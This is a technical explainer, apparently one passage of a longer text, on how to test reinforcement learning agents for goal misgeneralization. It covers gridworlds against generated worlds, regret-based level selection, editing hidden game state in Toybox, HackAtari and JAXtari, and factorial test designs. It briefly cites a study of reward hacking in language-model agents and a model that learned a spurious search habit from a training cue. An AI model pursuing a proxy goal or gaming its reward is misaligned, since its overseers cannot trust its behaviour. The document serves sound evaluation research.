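A search through more than 11,000 numbers will always turn up some extreme values, and not all of them are meaningful. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. These preferences were all between 45 and 50 per cent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the cycle almost certainly a statistical artefact. The strong preferences are more trustworthy because each was measured over 1,000 levels. That many levels make the measurement of one agent precise, but a behaviour seen in only one agent out of 512 gives a very poor estimate of how often it would appear in another batch.

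### What the channels leave unexplained

A red line on a black background is visible only in the red channel, so agents must use that channel to detect it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on this goal and expected no goal misgeneralization. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the yellow line looks exactly like the training goal, while the gem has the wrong shape. Yet the agents split roughly evenly between the line and the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know how to explain this.

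In other tests, some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80 per cent of episodes. If they had ignored the other line, they would sometimes have run into it and reached the red one less often. They seem to have steered around it, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that they may have treated it as a wall. If so, some agents may also have avoided the yellow line because of its green and taken the gem instead. A tester could check this by keeping the line's red value at 255 and raising its green value in steps from 0. The share of agents choosing the gem should rise as the green value does.

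Avoidance might also help to explain why a blue line disrupted some of the agents trained on yellow. An agent that used only the red or green channel should have had no trouble on a black background, since it could detect only the gem. But blue is the opposite of yellow in all three colour channels, and the network had not been trained with such an object, so it may not have ignored the line.

Some agents evidently recognized shape across colours. Agent-8894, trained on a yellow line, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would have gone to the gem in the second test, because it could not have seen the red line. Agent-1983, trained on a red line, slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, although blue and red share no colour channel. It also pursued the blue line competently when the alternative was green.

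The repairs also left some signs of a search routine. When both objects were invisible, some agents still ran into one after 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say what these agents were doing.

Agents with no overall preference are also hard to interpret, because a score of 50 per cent could come from an agent that is indifferent between the objects or from one that reliably takes the gem in some kinds of level and the line in others. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often with no obvious reason for the choice. They propose that subtle features of the environment influence it. In the maze, a tester could swap the positions of the two objects and see whether the agent goes to the same object or the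 same place.

### Related tests since

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 1,012-agent experiment. A similar problem has come up in tests of image classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,280 images by combining the shape of one class of object with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the software used to make the images separates shape from texture imperfectly, leaving some images with an ambiguous shape or texture. The benchmark measures shape bias as the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. A classifier with 30 shape answers and 10 texture answers gets the same score, 0.75, as one with 600 and 200, even though the first matched neither shape nor texture on nearly every image. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted preference against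 competence, which distinguishes such cases.

The closest later experiment with agents is by Brown and Young, whose coloured shapes avoided two of the original problems. They drew each square of their 8 by 8 mazes at 16 by 16 pixels, so objects were not reduced to a few pixels. Their red, green and blue objects each used a single channel, so each colour name matched one channel. Black was an exception because the walls were also black, and agents trained on black goals generalized by shape.

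Shape influenced agents more than colour on average in their experiments, but its influence varied widely between shapes. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects. One trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Brown and Young trained one agent for each combination of goals, so the contrast between those two agents could come from their training seeds. They also fitted a model to 298 agents, including some trained on two goals in turn or with a distracting object. They used it to estimate how strongly training on a feature makes agents pursue other objects that share it. The estimates were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, the same order as in those two agents.

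## Choosing between a small gridworld and a rich generated world

A tester first chooses how simple or rich a world to build. The smallest option is a *gridworld*, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes as a two-dimensional grid of cells, like a chessboard. The agent occupies one cell and can only interact with objects in that cell or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. Generated worlds like Procgen's are at the other extreme, with moving enemies, varied graphics and an image the agent has to interpret.

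### The case for a small world

Leike and colleagues favor small worlds because the agent has less to learn and fewer confounding factors can affect an experiment. They also propose gridworlds as a minimal safety check, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple environment is unlikely to behave safely in a real one, where testing is much harder.

A small gridworld also helps a tester who wants to separate features, because it can be searched completely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese in a maze with 123 open squares. The mouse can be on any of these and the cheese on any of the other 122, which gives 15,006 placements. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so running every placement once would take under 2 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the 200 million on which the agent trained.

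The tester can also compute the best possible result. If the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese has *d* steps, the highest return is

$$\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\gamma^{\,d-1},$$

which is 0 if walls cut the cheese off. A failure by the agent is then easy to tell from a level that nobody could solve. Even a game with keys and chests allows this. With three keys and ten chests, the agent can open three chests. There are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ordered choices of three chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program evaluate all 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences and keep the best.

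A small gridworld also makes it easier to change one thing at a time. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 30 by 30 gridworld for this reason. The experimenters could modify any of the environment's five components without changing the specification of the others.

Training in a small gridworld also takes less compute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a maze agent for 200 million steps in about 40 minutes on one A100 GPU. Cobbe and colleagues report about 24 GPU-hours, plus 60 CPU-hours, for the same number of steps in a Procgen game. The 36-fold difference in GPU time is only rough because the hardware and software differ, but savings on this scale make it practical to train hundreds of agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this after simplifying their maze, and Brown and Young did it with their coloured shapes.

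A small grid can still be hard for an agent to learn. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, used XLand-MiniGrid, a suite that can run thousands of gridworlds in parallel on one GPU. They could compute the exact sequence of subgoals for every task, but on 9 by 9 grids both of their training methods performed very poorly when the agent had to line up two objects to make a third. A tester can't find out what such an agent is pursuing until it has learned to do something.

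### The case for a rich world

Rich worlds train broader skills because an agent must handle new layouts, graphics and objects all at once. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that the agents needed as many as 10,000 to do about as well on unseen levels as on the levels they had trained on. Goal misgeneralization can't show up in a test if the agent lacks that breadth of skill.

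A rich world also contains features the tester did not plan to study. In CoinRun, for example, the end wall became a candidate goal even though nobody put it there as a rival to the coin. In a bare grid, an agent can only learn goals based on features the tester included, so a test may miss the kind of mistake that would matter most in practice.

Some questions can't be studied in a simple grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents grids of ones and zeros, with a separate channel for each kind of object, so there was no colour or shape to compare. When they rebuilt the colour-against-shape maze of Langosco and colleagues, they had to replace colour and shape with cheese and a dish. The peculiar results that Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced to the red, green and blue channels could not have appeared in that version.

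### DistShift and the fixed-route objection

The main objection to small worlds is that an agent may learn a fixed route instead of a goal. For example, Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* describes a task in MiniGrid, a library of small gridworlds, that is derived from one of the AI Safety Gridworlds. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a green goal square in the top-right corner without stepping into lava. The task has two slightly different variants, one for training and the other for testing. But the start and goal are in the same corners in both, so testing on the other variant cannot show whether the agent learned to reach the green square or the top-right corner.

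Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained an agent on DistShift whose policy was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. Each test checks whether a particular object is at a particular place in the agent's view. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree contained little more than two rules: keeping an empty square on the left, which in this grid means following the wall, and avoiding lava. When Marton placed the goal and the lava randomly, the agent got stuck. Policies that were not decision trees also got stuck, but were harder to inspect.

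Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization. Under the definition used here, it is lost competence, because an agent that gets stuck is not skilfully pursuing another goal. Without the tree, a tester who saw the agent miss the moved goal might have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the old corner.

*Bad Habits* (2023) offers a general explanation, which it calls *policy confounding*. An agent's policy determines which situations the agent meets, so it can create correlations that the environment itself does not contain. Suppose an agent always takes the same route along a wall. Being next to the wall then always coincides with being on course, so a rule based on the wall works until something pushes the agent off its path. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from failure in a changed environment, since the agent can fail even in its training environment if it arrives by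 an unfamiliar path. This suggests an easy check for any gridworld agent, which is to start it from every open square of the training grid and change nothing else.

The objection is to fixed layouts, so it applies to rich worlds too. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on Procgen levels that always came in the same order. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

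Marton solved the problem in DistShift by retraining with the goal and lava in random positions. The new tree included tests for the goal, and the agent reached it in the randomized grids. But this remedy randomizes too much for a study of goal misgeneralization, because a randomly placed goal is no longer confounded with the corner. The training levels should vary in everything except the relation between the features under study.

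### Three mazes with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues randomly generated their mazes. In the version with cheese in the top-left corner, each of the other 168 squares had a 25 per cent chance of being a wall, and the mouse started in a random open square. Their settings imply that ordinary training exposed an agent to about 1.6 million levels. No fixed list of moves could reach the corner in all these mazes.

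Each of the three environments has one generator that makes mostly non-distinguishing levels and another that makes mostly distinguishing ones. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of the training levels were distinguishing when ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
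| Cheese in the Corner | go to the top-left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. At 0.001 per cent, an agent in the corner maze would have met only about 16 distinguishing levels during training. The team trained agents for 200 million steps in the two cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests, then tested them on batches of 256 distinguishing levels.

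Ordinary training here means *domain randomization*, which draws levels from a fixed mixture. The alternatives choose levels according to *regret*, the gap between the best return possible in a level and what the current policy gets:

$$\text{regret}=V^{*}(\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V^{*}(\theta)$ is the best possible return in level θ, which in the corner maze is the $\gamma^{\,d-1}$ given above.

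If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is close to 0 when the cheese is there and close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere but reachable. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore find the ones that distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner, without anyone specifying that the corner is the proxy.

One such method, prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 high-regret levels and trains the agent on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels by applying 12 small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Each method ran with two estimates of the best possible return, the exact value from a solver and the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

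In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomization needed 10 per cent. ACCEL with the exact solver produced it in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. But in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimated best return did worse than domain randomization. When there were few chests, the agent rarely got a high return by luck, so the estimate was too low and the method passed over levels it should have kept.

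The agents scored well on non-distinguishing levels, except for those trained only on distinguishing Keys and Chests levels. When agents had a low true return on distinguishing levels, their proxy return was high, so they had not simply lost their skills. A proxy is hard to define for Keys and Chests, so the team counted the keys the agent was carrying. At most three were useful, so a larger number suggested that the agent was collecting too many.

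Other experiments varied the conditions:

- With 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels in the dish maze, domain randomization gradually overcame the problem when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.
- When ACCEL's edits could freely move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. Somebody still had to build a world in which those edits were possible.
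- In the dish maze, the agent's input normally contained six identical copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, every method was fairly robust even at small shares. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail.

The experiment with the copies matters most for interpreting the table. The 1 per cent threshold in the dish maze depends partly on how conspicuous the team made the dish, so neither 1 nor 10 per cent should be treated as a general safety margin. The evidence is firmer that choosing levels by regret can increase the influence of rare exceptions.

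Some of the maps of cheese positions contained blind spots, where the agent failed to get the cheese although it succeeded nearby. A test with a few random cheese positions could easily have missed them. The maps used only one of the eight training seeds, so these particular spots may be specific to that agent.

### Side effects that nobody sees

In a rich world, an edit can change much more than the tester intended. Its effects pass through the level generator, the game's rules and the drawing of the image before they reach the agent, and any of these steps can introduce a new difference. For example, a line disappeared when Procgen shrank the maze image, and unused keys piled up on the screen in the altered Heist game. Neither edit looked wrong in the game's code. This is a serious objection to rich worlds, because an unnoticed side effect can produce the same behaviour that the tester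 expected from a wrong goal.

Changing a feature in a small world can have side effects too, but the tester is more likely to find and measure them. Moving the cheese out of the corner made it easier to reach, because walls are more likely to seal off a corner than a square in the interior. Using a solver, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the cheese was unreachable in about 18 per cent of non-distinguishing levels and 7 per cent of distinguishing ones. When the dish was separated from the cheese, a dish in a narrow passage blocked the way to the cheese, because touching the dish ended the episode. The solver therefore had to treat the dish as a wall. For Procgen, by comparison, Cobbe and colleagues could say only that they believed more than 99 per cent of levels to be solvable.

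### What carries over to larger systems

A gridworld can be given to a much larger system, but it may then measure something other than what it was designed to test. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and ran four language models on them without further training. In the lava world, where the maximum score is about 40, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 and the best of the four, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged −7. GPT-5-mini went around the lava and reached the goal in one episode, but in another it walked into the lava because it had misjudged where the gap was.

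These models, now superseded, had not trained on a fixed version of the grid, so their low scores are not evidence that they learned its layout instead of its goal. GPT-5-mini made a spatial reasoning mistake. This also weakens the idea of a minimal safety check, because failure in a simple world is a warning only if the tester knows why the system failed. Marton's agent failed because of its training layouts, since the same algorithm succeeded once they varied.

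Changing one feature while keeping the rest fixed carries over to richer settings better than the grids themselves do. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. During training, a tag resembling a web-index entry appeared on every factual question and on no maths question. They then gave the model the same maths questions with and without the tag. On a set of school-level problems, its rate of search calls was 40.1 per cent with the tag and 0.9 per cent without it. Accuracy was similar, at 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 per cent without it, so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the tag's effect on searching.

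The amount of confounding that causes trouble carries over less well. For another cue, Yang and colleagues found that the habit appeared when at least 80 per cent of the training questions with the cue were search questions, and largely vanished at 70 per cent. Removing the habit therefore took exceptions in up to 30 per cent of those questions, compared with 10 per cent of levels in the corner maze and 1 per cent in the dish maze. Each condition had only one training seed, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

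### A rule for choosing, and a case for both

A tester should use the smallest world that meets three requirements. It must contain the features being tested in a form the agent can perceive, its layouts must vary enough that the agent can't earn the reward by following a fixed route, and the agent must be able to learn the skills that either candidate goal requires. A gridworld is enough to test whether an agent follows the cheese or the corner. Testing the effect of colour requires images, but they can show a small maze. A rich world is necessary to find out which of many unplanned features an agent will pick up, or whether a failure still occurs among enemies, jumps and changing scenery.

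Where the budget allows, it makes sense to train agents in the small gridworld first. Training one Procgen agent takes 24 GPU-hours, enough to train about 36 agents in the corner maze. With those 36, the tester can measure how much results vary between training seeds and check whether the scoring can distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence, before training a few agents in the rich world.

A tester can also start with a rich environment and rebuild it as a smaller one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt all three of their environments from games in which Langosco and colleagues had already found failures, which let them vary the share of distinguishing levels over several orders of magnitude. If the small and rich versions give different results, the tester can add the missing parts back one at a time, such as the coloured image or the moving enemies, until the results agree.

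## Simulators that let the tester change hidden state

Moving a coin takes a line or two of code if the simulator exposes the coin's position, and can be impossible if it doesn't. To edit the latent state, a tester needs a simulator with:

- readable state, including variables that do not appear on the screen, such as the direction an enemy will turn next
- writable state
- a way to pause the game and resume it from an altered state
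- a renderer that redraws the image from the altered state, so that the agent sees the change
- repeatable random numbers, so that the edited and unedited games continue with the same chance events.

Many simulators offer only some of these capabilities. Procgen can save and restore a game, according to its documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, but the saved state is an unlabeled string of bytes. A tester can use it to replay the same moment many times, but not to find the coin and move it.

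Randomness is easiest to repeat when the random numbers are part of the state. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a rebuilt set of Atari games, stores the random key in the state, so copying the state also copies the randomness. Even then, editing one copy can change random events that the edit was not meant to affect. For example, if all the enemies draw their turns from one sequence of random numbers, removing one enemy changes the turns that the others make. Giving each enemy its own sequence prevents this.

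### Exporting, editing and resuming a game

*TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary et al., 2019) describes a suite of three Atari-like games designed for such edits. Each game has a configuration, for data that normally stays the same throughout an episode, and a state, for data that can change from frame to frame. The tester pauses the game, exports the data as text, alters it in Python and resumes.

One of the games is Amidar, in which the player runs along a grid of tracks, filling in each line segment by crossing it and avoiding five enemies. A simplified state record, with only two of the enemies, might look like this:

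```
{
  "random_state": 81723,
  "player": {"x": 14, "y": 9},
  "enemies": [
    {"x": 3,  "y": 0,  "path_step": 41},
    {"x": 20, "y": 12, "path_step": 7}
  ],
  "filled_segments": [12, 13]
}
```

To see how the agent handles one more filled segment, the tester copies the record and changes the last line to `[12, 13, 40]`. Before letting the agent play, the tester should load the edited record and export it again to confirm that nothing else has changed. The tester should also draw the image at the agent's resolution to check that segment 40 looks filled.

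The tester should then run the game for a few steps and export it again, because some edits don't last. Tosch and colleagues observed that the enemies in the original Amidar move in fixed loops, probably read from a lookup table. If a tester changes an enemy's `x` and `y` but not its `path_step`, the enemy jumps back to its place in the loop on the next step. To move the enemy permanently, the tester has to change `path_step` as well.

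Once the edit passes these checks, the agent continues playing from each record, and any systematic difference in its behaviour comes from the extra segment. An agent that makes random choices needs many runs from each record. In *TOYBOX*, an earlier paper on the same software, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) ran 30 trials per test condition.

Many Atari agents receive the three previous images along with the current one, so after an edit in the middle of an episode, the older images still show the old state. A moved object then appears to jump, which never happens in ordinary play. The tester can avoid this by making the edit before the episode starts, or by redrawing the older images with the same edit.

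### Rebuilding a game with open state

The Arcade Learning Environment, the usual platform for training agents on Atari games, runs the original programs in an emulator, and their source code is not public. Toybox replaces three of these programs with new versions that give the tester full control. Foley and colleagues used Toybox to check a popular claim about Breakout.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Researchers had suggested that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so the ball gets behind it and hits many in quick succession. Foley and colleagues created boards with a nearly finished tunnel by removing every brick but one from a column, repeating this for each brick on the board. They measured how long agents took to hit the remaining brick. An agent that seeks tunnels should finish one quickly wherever it is. One agent mostly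 sent the ball to the right side of the screen whatever the arrangement of bricks, and another, with five times as much training, sent it to the central column.

Foley and colleagues rejected the claim for these agents. However, the same agents were also slow to hit some bricks that were alone on the board, so they may have had poor aim. The test therefore can't fully establish whether they lacked the goal or the skill to achieve it.

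Tosch and colleagues show how an open simulator helps with such ambiguities. To test whether an Amidar agent had learned to avoid enemies, they started all the enemies close to the player and changed how the enemies moved. The agent did surprisingly well, but only because it used its limited supply of jumps to get past the enemies at the start. With jumps disabled, it died quickly unless the enemies followed their original loops. Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents may have memorized the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them.

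A rebuilt game differs slightly from the original. The Toybox team had no source code and few written specifications, some of which contained errors. For example, the Atari manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that does not exist. To evaluate their copies, they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on each version of each game. The algorithms ranked in roughly the same order on the copies as on the originals. Toybox's Space Invaders has only the first level, so its scores are not comparable with those from the original game.

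JAXtari covers more than 45 games. An agent can train from images on one game for 100 million steps in under an hour on one A100 GPU. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on the unmodified versions of 15 games and found that most modifications lowered the agents' scores. They caution that some modifications also change the objective or the difficulty, which makes the lower scores hard to interpret.

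They also acknowledge that small differences in timing, collisions and random numbers remain, and that trained agents do not transfer directly between independently written simulators. A tester therefore can't use a rebuilt game to study an agent that has already trained on the original. The tester has to train a new agent on the rebuilt version or find a way to edit the original game.

### Overwriting the memory of a closed game

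The Atari console's working memory has 128 one-byte cells. The emulator lets users read and overwrite them, but it is hard to know what each cell does. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work that matched cells to the positions, colours and other properties of objects on the screen. Its software overwrites selected cells, either once when the game resets or at every step. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black.

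Their best-known edit is to Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The computer opponent moves its paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle's height and the ball's height are confounded features. An agent can return the ball by tracking either one.

To separate them, HackAtari freezes the opponent while the ball approaches the agent (Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). At each step, the software reads the cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed. If the ball is heading for the agent, the software overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its value from the previous step. The opponent stays where it hit the ball until the agent returns the shot.

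Finding the cell that controls the opponent's paddle took some work, because Pong stores the paddle's position in both cell 21 and cell 50. Only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle. If a tester overwrites cell 50, the game replaces the new value on the next step.

A game of Pong goes to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. In the 2024 tests by Delfosse and colleagues, agents trained on the original game averaged 16.0 on it and −12.6 against the freezing opponent. Agents trained on the altered game averaged 18.1, so the edit had not made Pong too hard. These results are consistent with the original agents tracking the opponent, but those agents could also have done badly because they had never seen the opponent stop moving. Recording the paddles would help distinguish these explanations, since an agent that tracks the opponent should move to the height where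 the opponent froze.

By 2025 HackAtari had more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues had used some of them to compare agents with people. But HackAtari only lets a tester change what the game stores in memory. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders past monkeys, it can stop the monkeys from appearing but can't move the ladders, because their positions are not in memory. The JAXtari team, which includes several HackAtari authors, say that memory edits mostly switch off parts of a game. Their rebuilt Kangaroo lets the tester move the ladders.

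### Adding options to a level generator

For games that generate their own levels, a tester can add controls to the generator. US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* (ProcgenOOD) does this for Procgen by letting the user withhold player images, enemy images, backgrounds, or platform difficulties that the generator normally draws from. The user can also apply all the options that a game supports at once. Two of the 16 games, Chaser and Plunder, support none of these options.

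The user also chooses what fraction of the values to withhold, separately for training and testing. For example, an agent could train on CoinRun with about half of the backgrounds and then be tested on all of them. Where the values have a natural order, as platform difficulties do, the user can withhold the high end of the range to test extrapolation or the middle to test interpolation.

ProcgenOOD's options control which settings a feature can take, but not which features appear together. A tester can check whether an unfamiliar background hurts an agent's performance, but can't move the coin in CoinRun or make one enemy always appear with one background. So a tester can't use ProcgenOOD to confound two features in training or separate them in a test.

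To do that, the tester has to change the game's C++ code, as Langosco and colleagues did. The code specific to each game is often under 300 lines, according to *Procgen Benchmark*. The same documentation shows how to make a hidden variable readable from Python, with the number of keys the player holds in Heist as the example. In the Keys and Chests experiment, a tester could use that count to measure how many surplus keys the agent had collected.

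### Five edits to Amidar

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is an early demonstration of what editing latent state can reveal. For the paper, Witty, Lee and colleagues built Intervenidar, a version of Amidar in which users can move the player and enemies, fill any of the 88 line segments, and change the board. They distinguish adding or removing an entity from changing one of its parameters, such as an enemy's position.

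Witty and colleagues trained a deep Q-network agent, which estimates the return from each possible action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Its score stopped improving after about 50 million actions. The game always started the same way and had no randomness, so the agent could score highly without learning to play from any other position.

They then made five kinds of edit, always before play began. Removing enemies or adding a segment changes which entities exist, and the other edits change parameters. For comparison, they trained a new agent on each edited version. The last column gives the new agent's reward as a percentage of the baseline, which is the original agent's reward on the ordinary game.

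| Edit | New agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment in a random place | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill one to four segments that are not next to each other | 77% |
| Start the player in a random free place | 90% |

The original agent did much worse after small changes. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though the board was closer to completion. Filling segments and moving the player's starting position hurt its performance most. After these edits, the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed any segment.

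The edits alone could not have removed that much reward. Filling four of the 88 segments leaves more than 95 per cent of them to cross. A new agent trained with filled segments earned 77 per cent of the baseline, and one trained with random starting positions earned 90 per cent. These versions of the game were therefore playable, but the original agent had not learned to play them.

The 14 per cent for removing enemies probably reflects a poor training run rather than the reward available, since a game with fewer enemies should be easier. Witty and colleagues trained only one agent on each edited version, so they could not tell a difficult condition from an unlucky training seed. A high score from a new agent shows that a condition is playable, but a low score could have either cause.

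The network's estimates of return help explain the collapse. On the ordinary game, its errors were small and roughly balanced between overestimates and underestimates. In the altered states it always overestimated the return, and the larger the error, the less reward the agent earned. Witty and colleagues also compared activity in the network's last layer in these states with its activity on the training data. The activity was furthest from anything in training when segments had been filled or the starting position was new.

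The most effective of several attempts to make the agent less fragile was to begin each training episode with 50 random actions, which nearly doubled the reward after all five kinds of edit. Halving the size of the fully connected layers helped somewhat. Training for longer raised the score on the ordinary game but slightly lowered it on the edited ones.

An agent that stands still has lost its competence, so this was not goal misgeneralization. It resembles the agent Marton trained on a fixed grid, which got stuck when the goal and the lava moved. A tester can use edits to find out what an agent is pursuing only if its training was varied enough for it to stay competent after the edits.

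### Unvisited, unreachable and impossible states

An agent may be unfamiliar with a state because it never went there, or because nothing it could have done would have led there. Witty and colleagues make this distinction precise. Let $S$ be all the states for which the game's rules define what happens next. A state is *on-policy* if the agent, following its learned policy from the normal start, meets it with more than some small probability. It is *reachable* if any policy at all would meet it with more than that probability. Then

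$$S_{\text{off}}=S_{\text{reachable}}\setminus S_{\text{on}},\qquad S_{\text{unreachable}}=S\setminus S_{\text{reachable}}.$$

The *off-policy* states in $S_{\text{off}}$ are ones the agent could visit but does not. Witty and colleagues use a small grid to show how these differ from states the agent cannot reach. Every move takes the agent one column to the right, so from a fixed start it can never get to the upper left corner. That corner is still a valid starting state, because the agent can reach the goal from there.

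A tester can produce off-policy states without an open simulator. Witty and colleagues did so by having the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by letting it take over a game that a person or another agent had begun. These methods have two drawbacks that editing the starting state avoids. The agent may have visited the same states during training, before its policy settled, so it might succeed there from memory. And after several hundred steps of someone else's play, the player, the enemies and the filled segments are all in unfamiliar places, so the tester can't tell which of them caused a failure.

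Unreachable states are still possible under the game's rules. An edit can also produce a state that breaks the rules, such as a player inside a wall, and an agent's behaviour there provides no evidence about its skill or its goal. Witty and colleagues exclude such states, along with arbitrary arrangements of pixels. They treat changes to the rules as a separate kind of test, because a rule change can make a correct policy wrong.

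Some legal states are also useless for testing. When Foley and colleagues varied the angle at which the ball starts in Breakout, no agent scored when the ball started horizontally. Breakout has no gravity, so the ball bounced from side to side forever and never reached the bricks or the paddle. A program that checked only whether the ball was on the board would have accepted this state, so the tester also needs evidence that success is possible from a given state, such as a solver's solution or another agent's score.

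Simple restrictions prevent many bad states. When Witty and colleagues moved the player's starting position, they left at least one free tile between the player and any enemy so that the agent would not die before it could act. Procgen's generator has no such safeguard in Jumper. In about 7 per cent of levels, the player starts on top of the goal or an obstacle, and the episode ends after one step. A tester who edits Jumper should count these levels before and after the edit, or remove them from both the original and edited sets.

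Whether a test needs states the agent can't reach depends on where the confounding came from. If a generator always puts the cheese in the corner, nothing the mouse does will put it elsewhere, so the tester has to edit the maze or the generator. But if the mouse always follows the same wall out of habit, it can still reach the squares away from the wall. The tester can get it there with a few random moves and see whether it still finds the cheese.

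## Crossing features in full and fractional factorial designs

Crossing features gives a *factorial design*. Ronald Fisher argued for such designs in a 1926 essay on farm trials, against the view that an experiment should address only one question at a time. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, Fisher could not yet point to any successful experiment built on these principles. By 1935 many national agricultural research organisations were using them.

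### From candidate goals to test conditions

A tester starts by listing candidate goals and writing each one as a rule for earning reward. For Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse, the intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the rival goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the top-left corner for the first time. Without "for the first time", the mouse could collect reward repeatedly by stepping in and out of the corner, and the best policy for the rival goal would be quite different.

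A feature is a candidate factor if changing it can make two goals lead to different behaviour. "Reach the coin" and "go right" lead to different behaviour when the coin is not at the right end, so the coin's position becomes a factor. "Reach any coin" and "reach a yellow coin" lead to different behaviour when the coin is blue, so colour becomes another.

Each factor should include its setting from training and at least one new setting. Using a single new colour is risky because that colour may have its own peculiarities, as the red and green lines did in the maze tests of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. If only two settings can be tested, such as yellow from training and a new blue, the tester should describe the result as a comparison of yellow with blue, not of the trained colour with new colours in general.

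Some combinations of features are impossible or useless. A coin can't be inside a wall, a black coin can't be seen against a black background, and a level with no coins has no coin colour. The tester excludes these combinations before running the tests. Excluding them can leave two factors partly or wholly confounded, so the tester should check which effects the design can still separate.

The last step is to write down what each candidate goal predicts in each condition. The table does this for a coin game with two factors. Its last column gives invented rates at which an agent touches the coin.

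| Coin position | Coin colour | "Go right" | "Reach any coin" | "Reach a yellow coin" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right end | yellow (trained) | touches | touches | touches | 0.95 |
| right end | blue (new) | touches | touches | no prediction | 0.90 |
| middle | yellow (trained) | misses | touches | touches | 0.30 |
| middle | blue (new) | misses | touches | no prediction | 0.20 |

The goal "reach a yellow coin" does not predict what the agent will do in a level without a yellow coin. The tester has to either assume a behavior for that case, such as running right, or add a yellow coin elsewhere in the level, which turns the condition into a choice test.

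### Main effects and interactions

The *main effect* of a factor is the difference it makes on average over the settings of the other factors. Let A be a factor with settings + and −, and let ȳ be the average result. Then

$$\text{ME}(A)=\bar y(A+)-\bar y(A-).$$

With + for the training setting, the main effects in the coin game are

$$\text{position: } \frac{0.95+0.90}{2}-\frac{0.30+0.20}{2}=0.675,$$

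$$\text{colour: } \frac{0.95+0.30}{2}-\frac{0.90+0.20}{2}=0.075.$$

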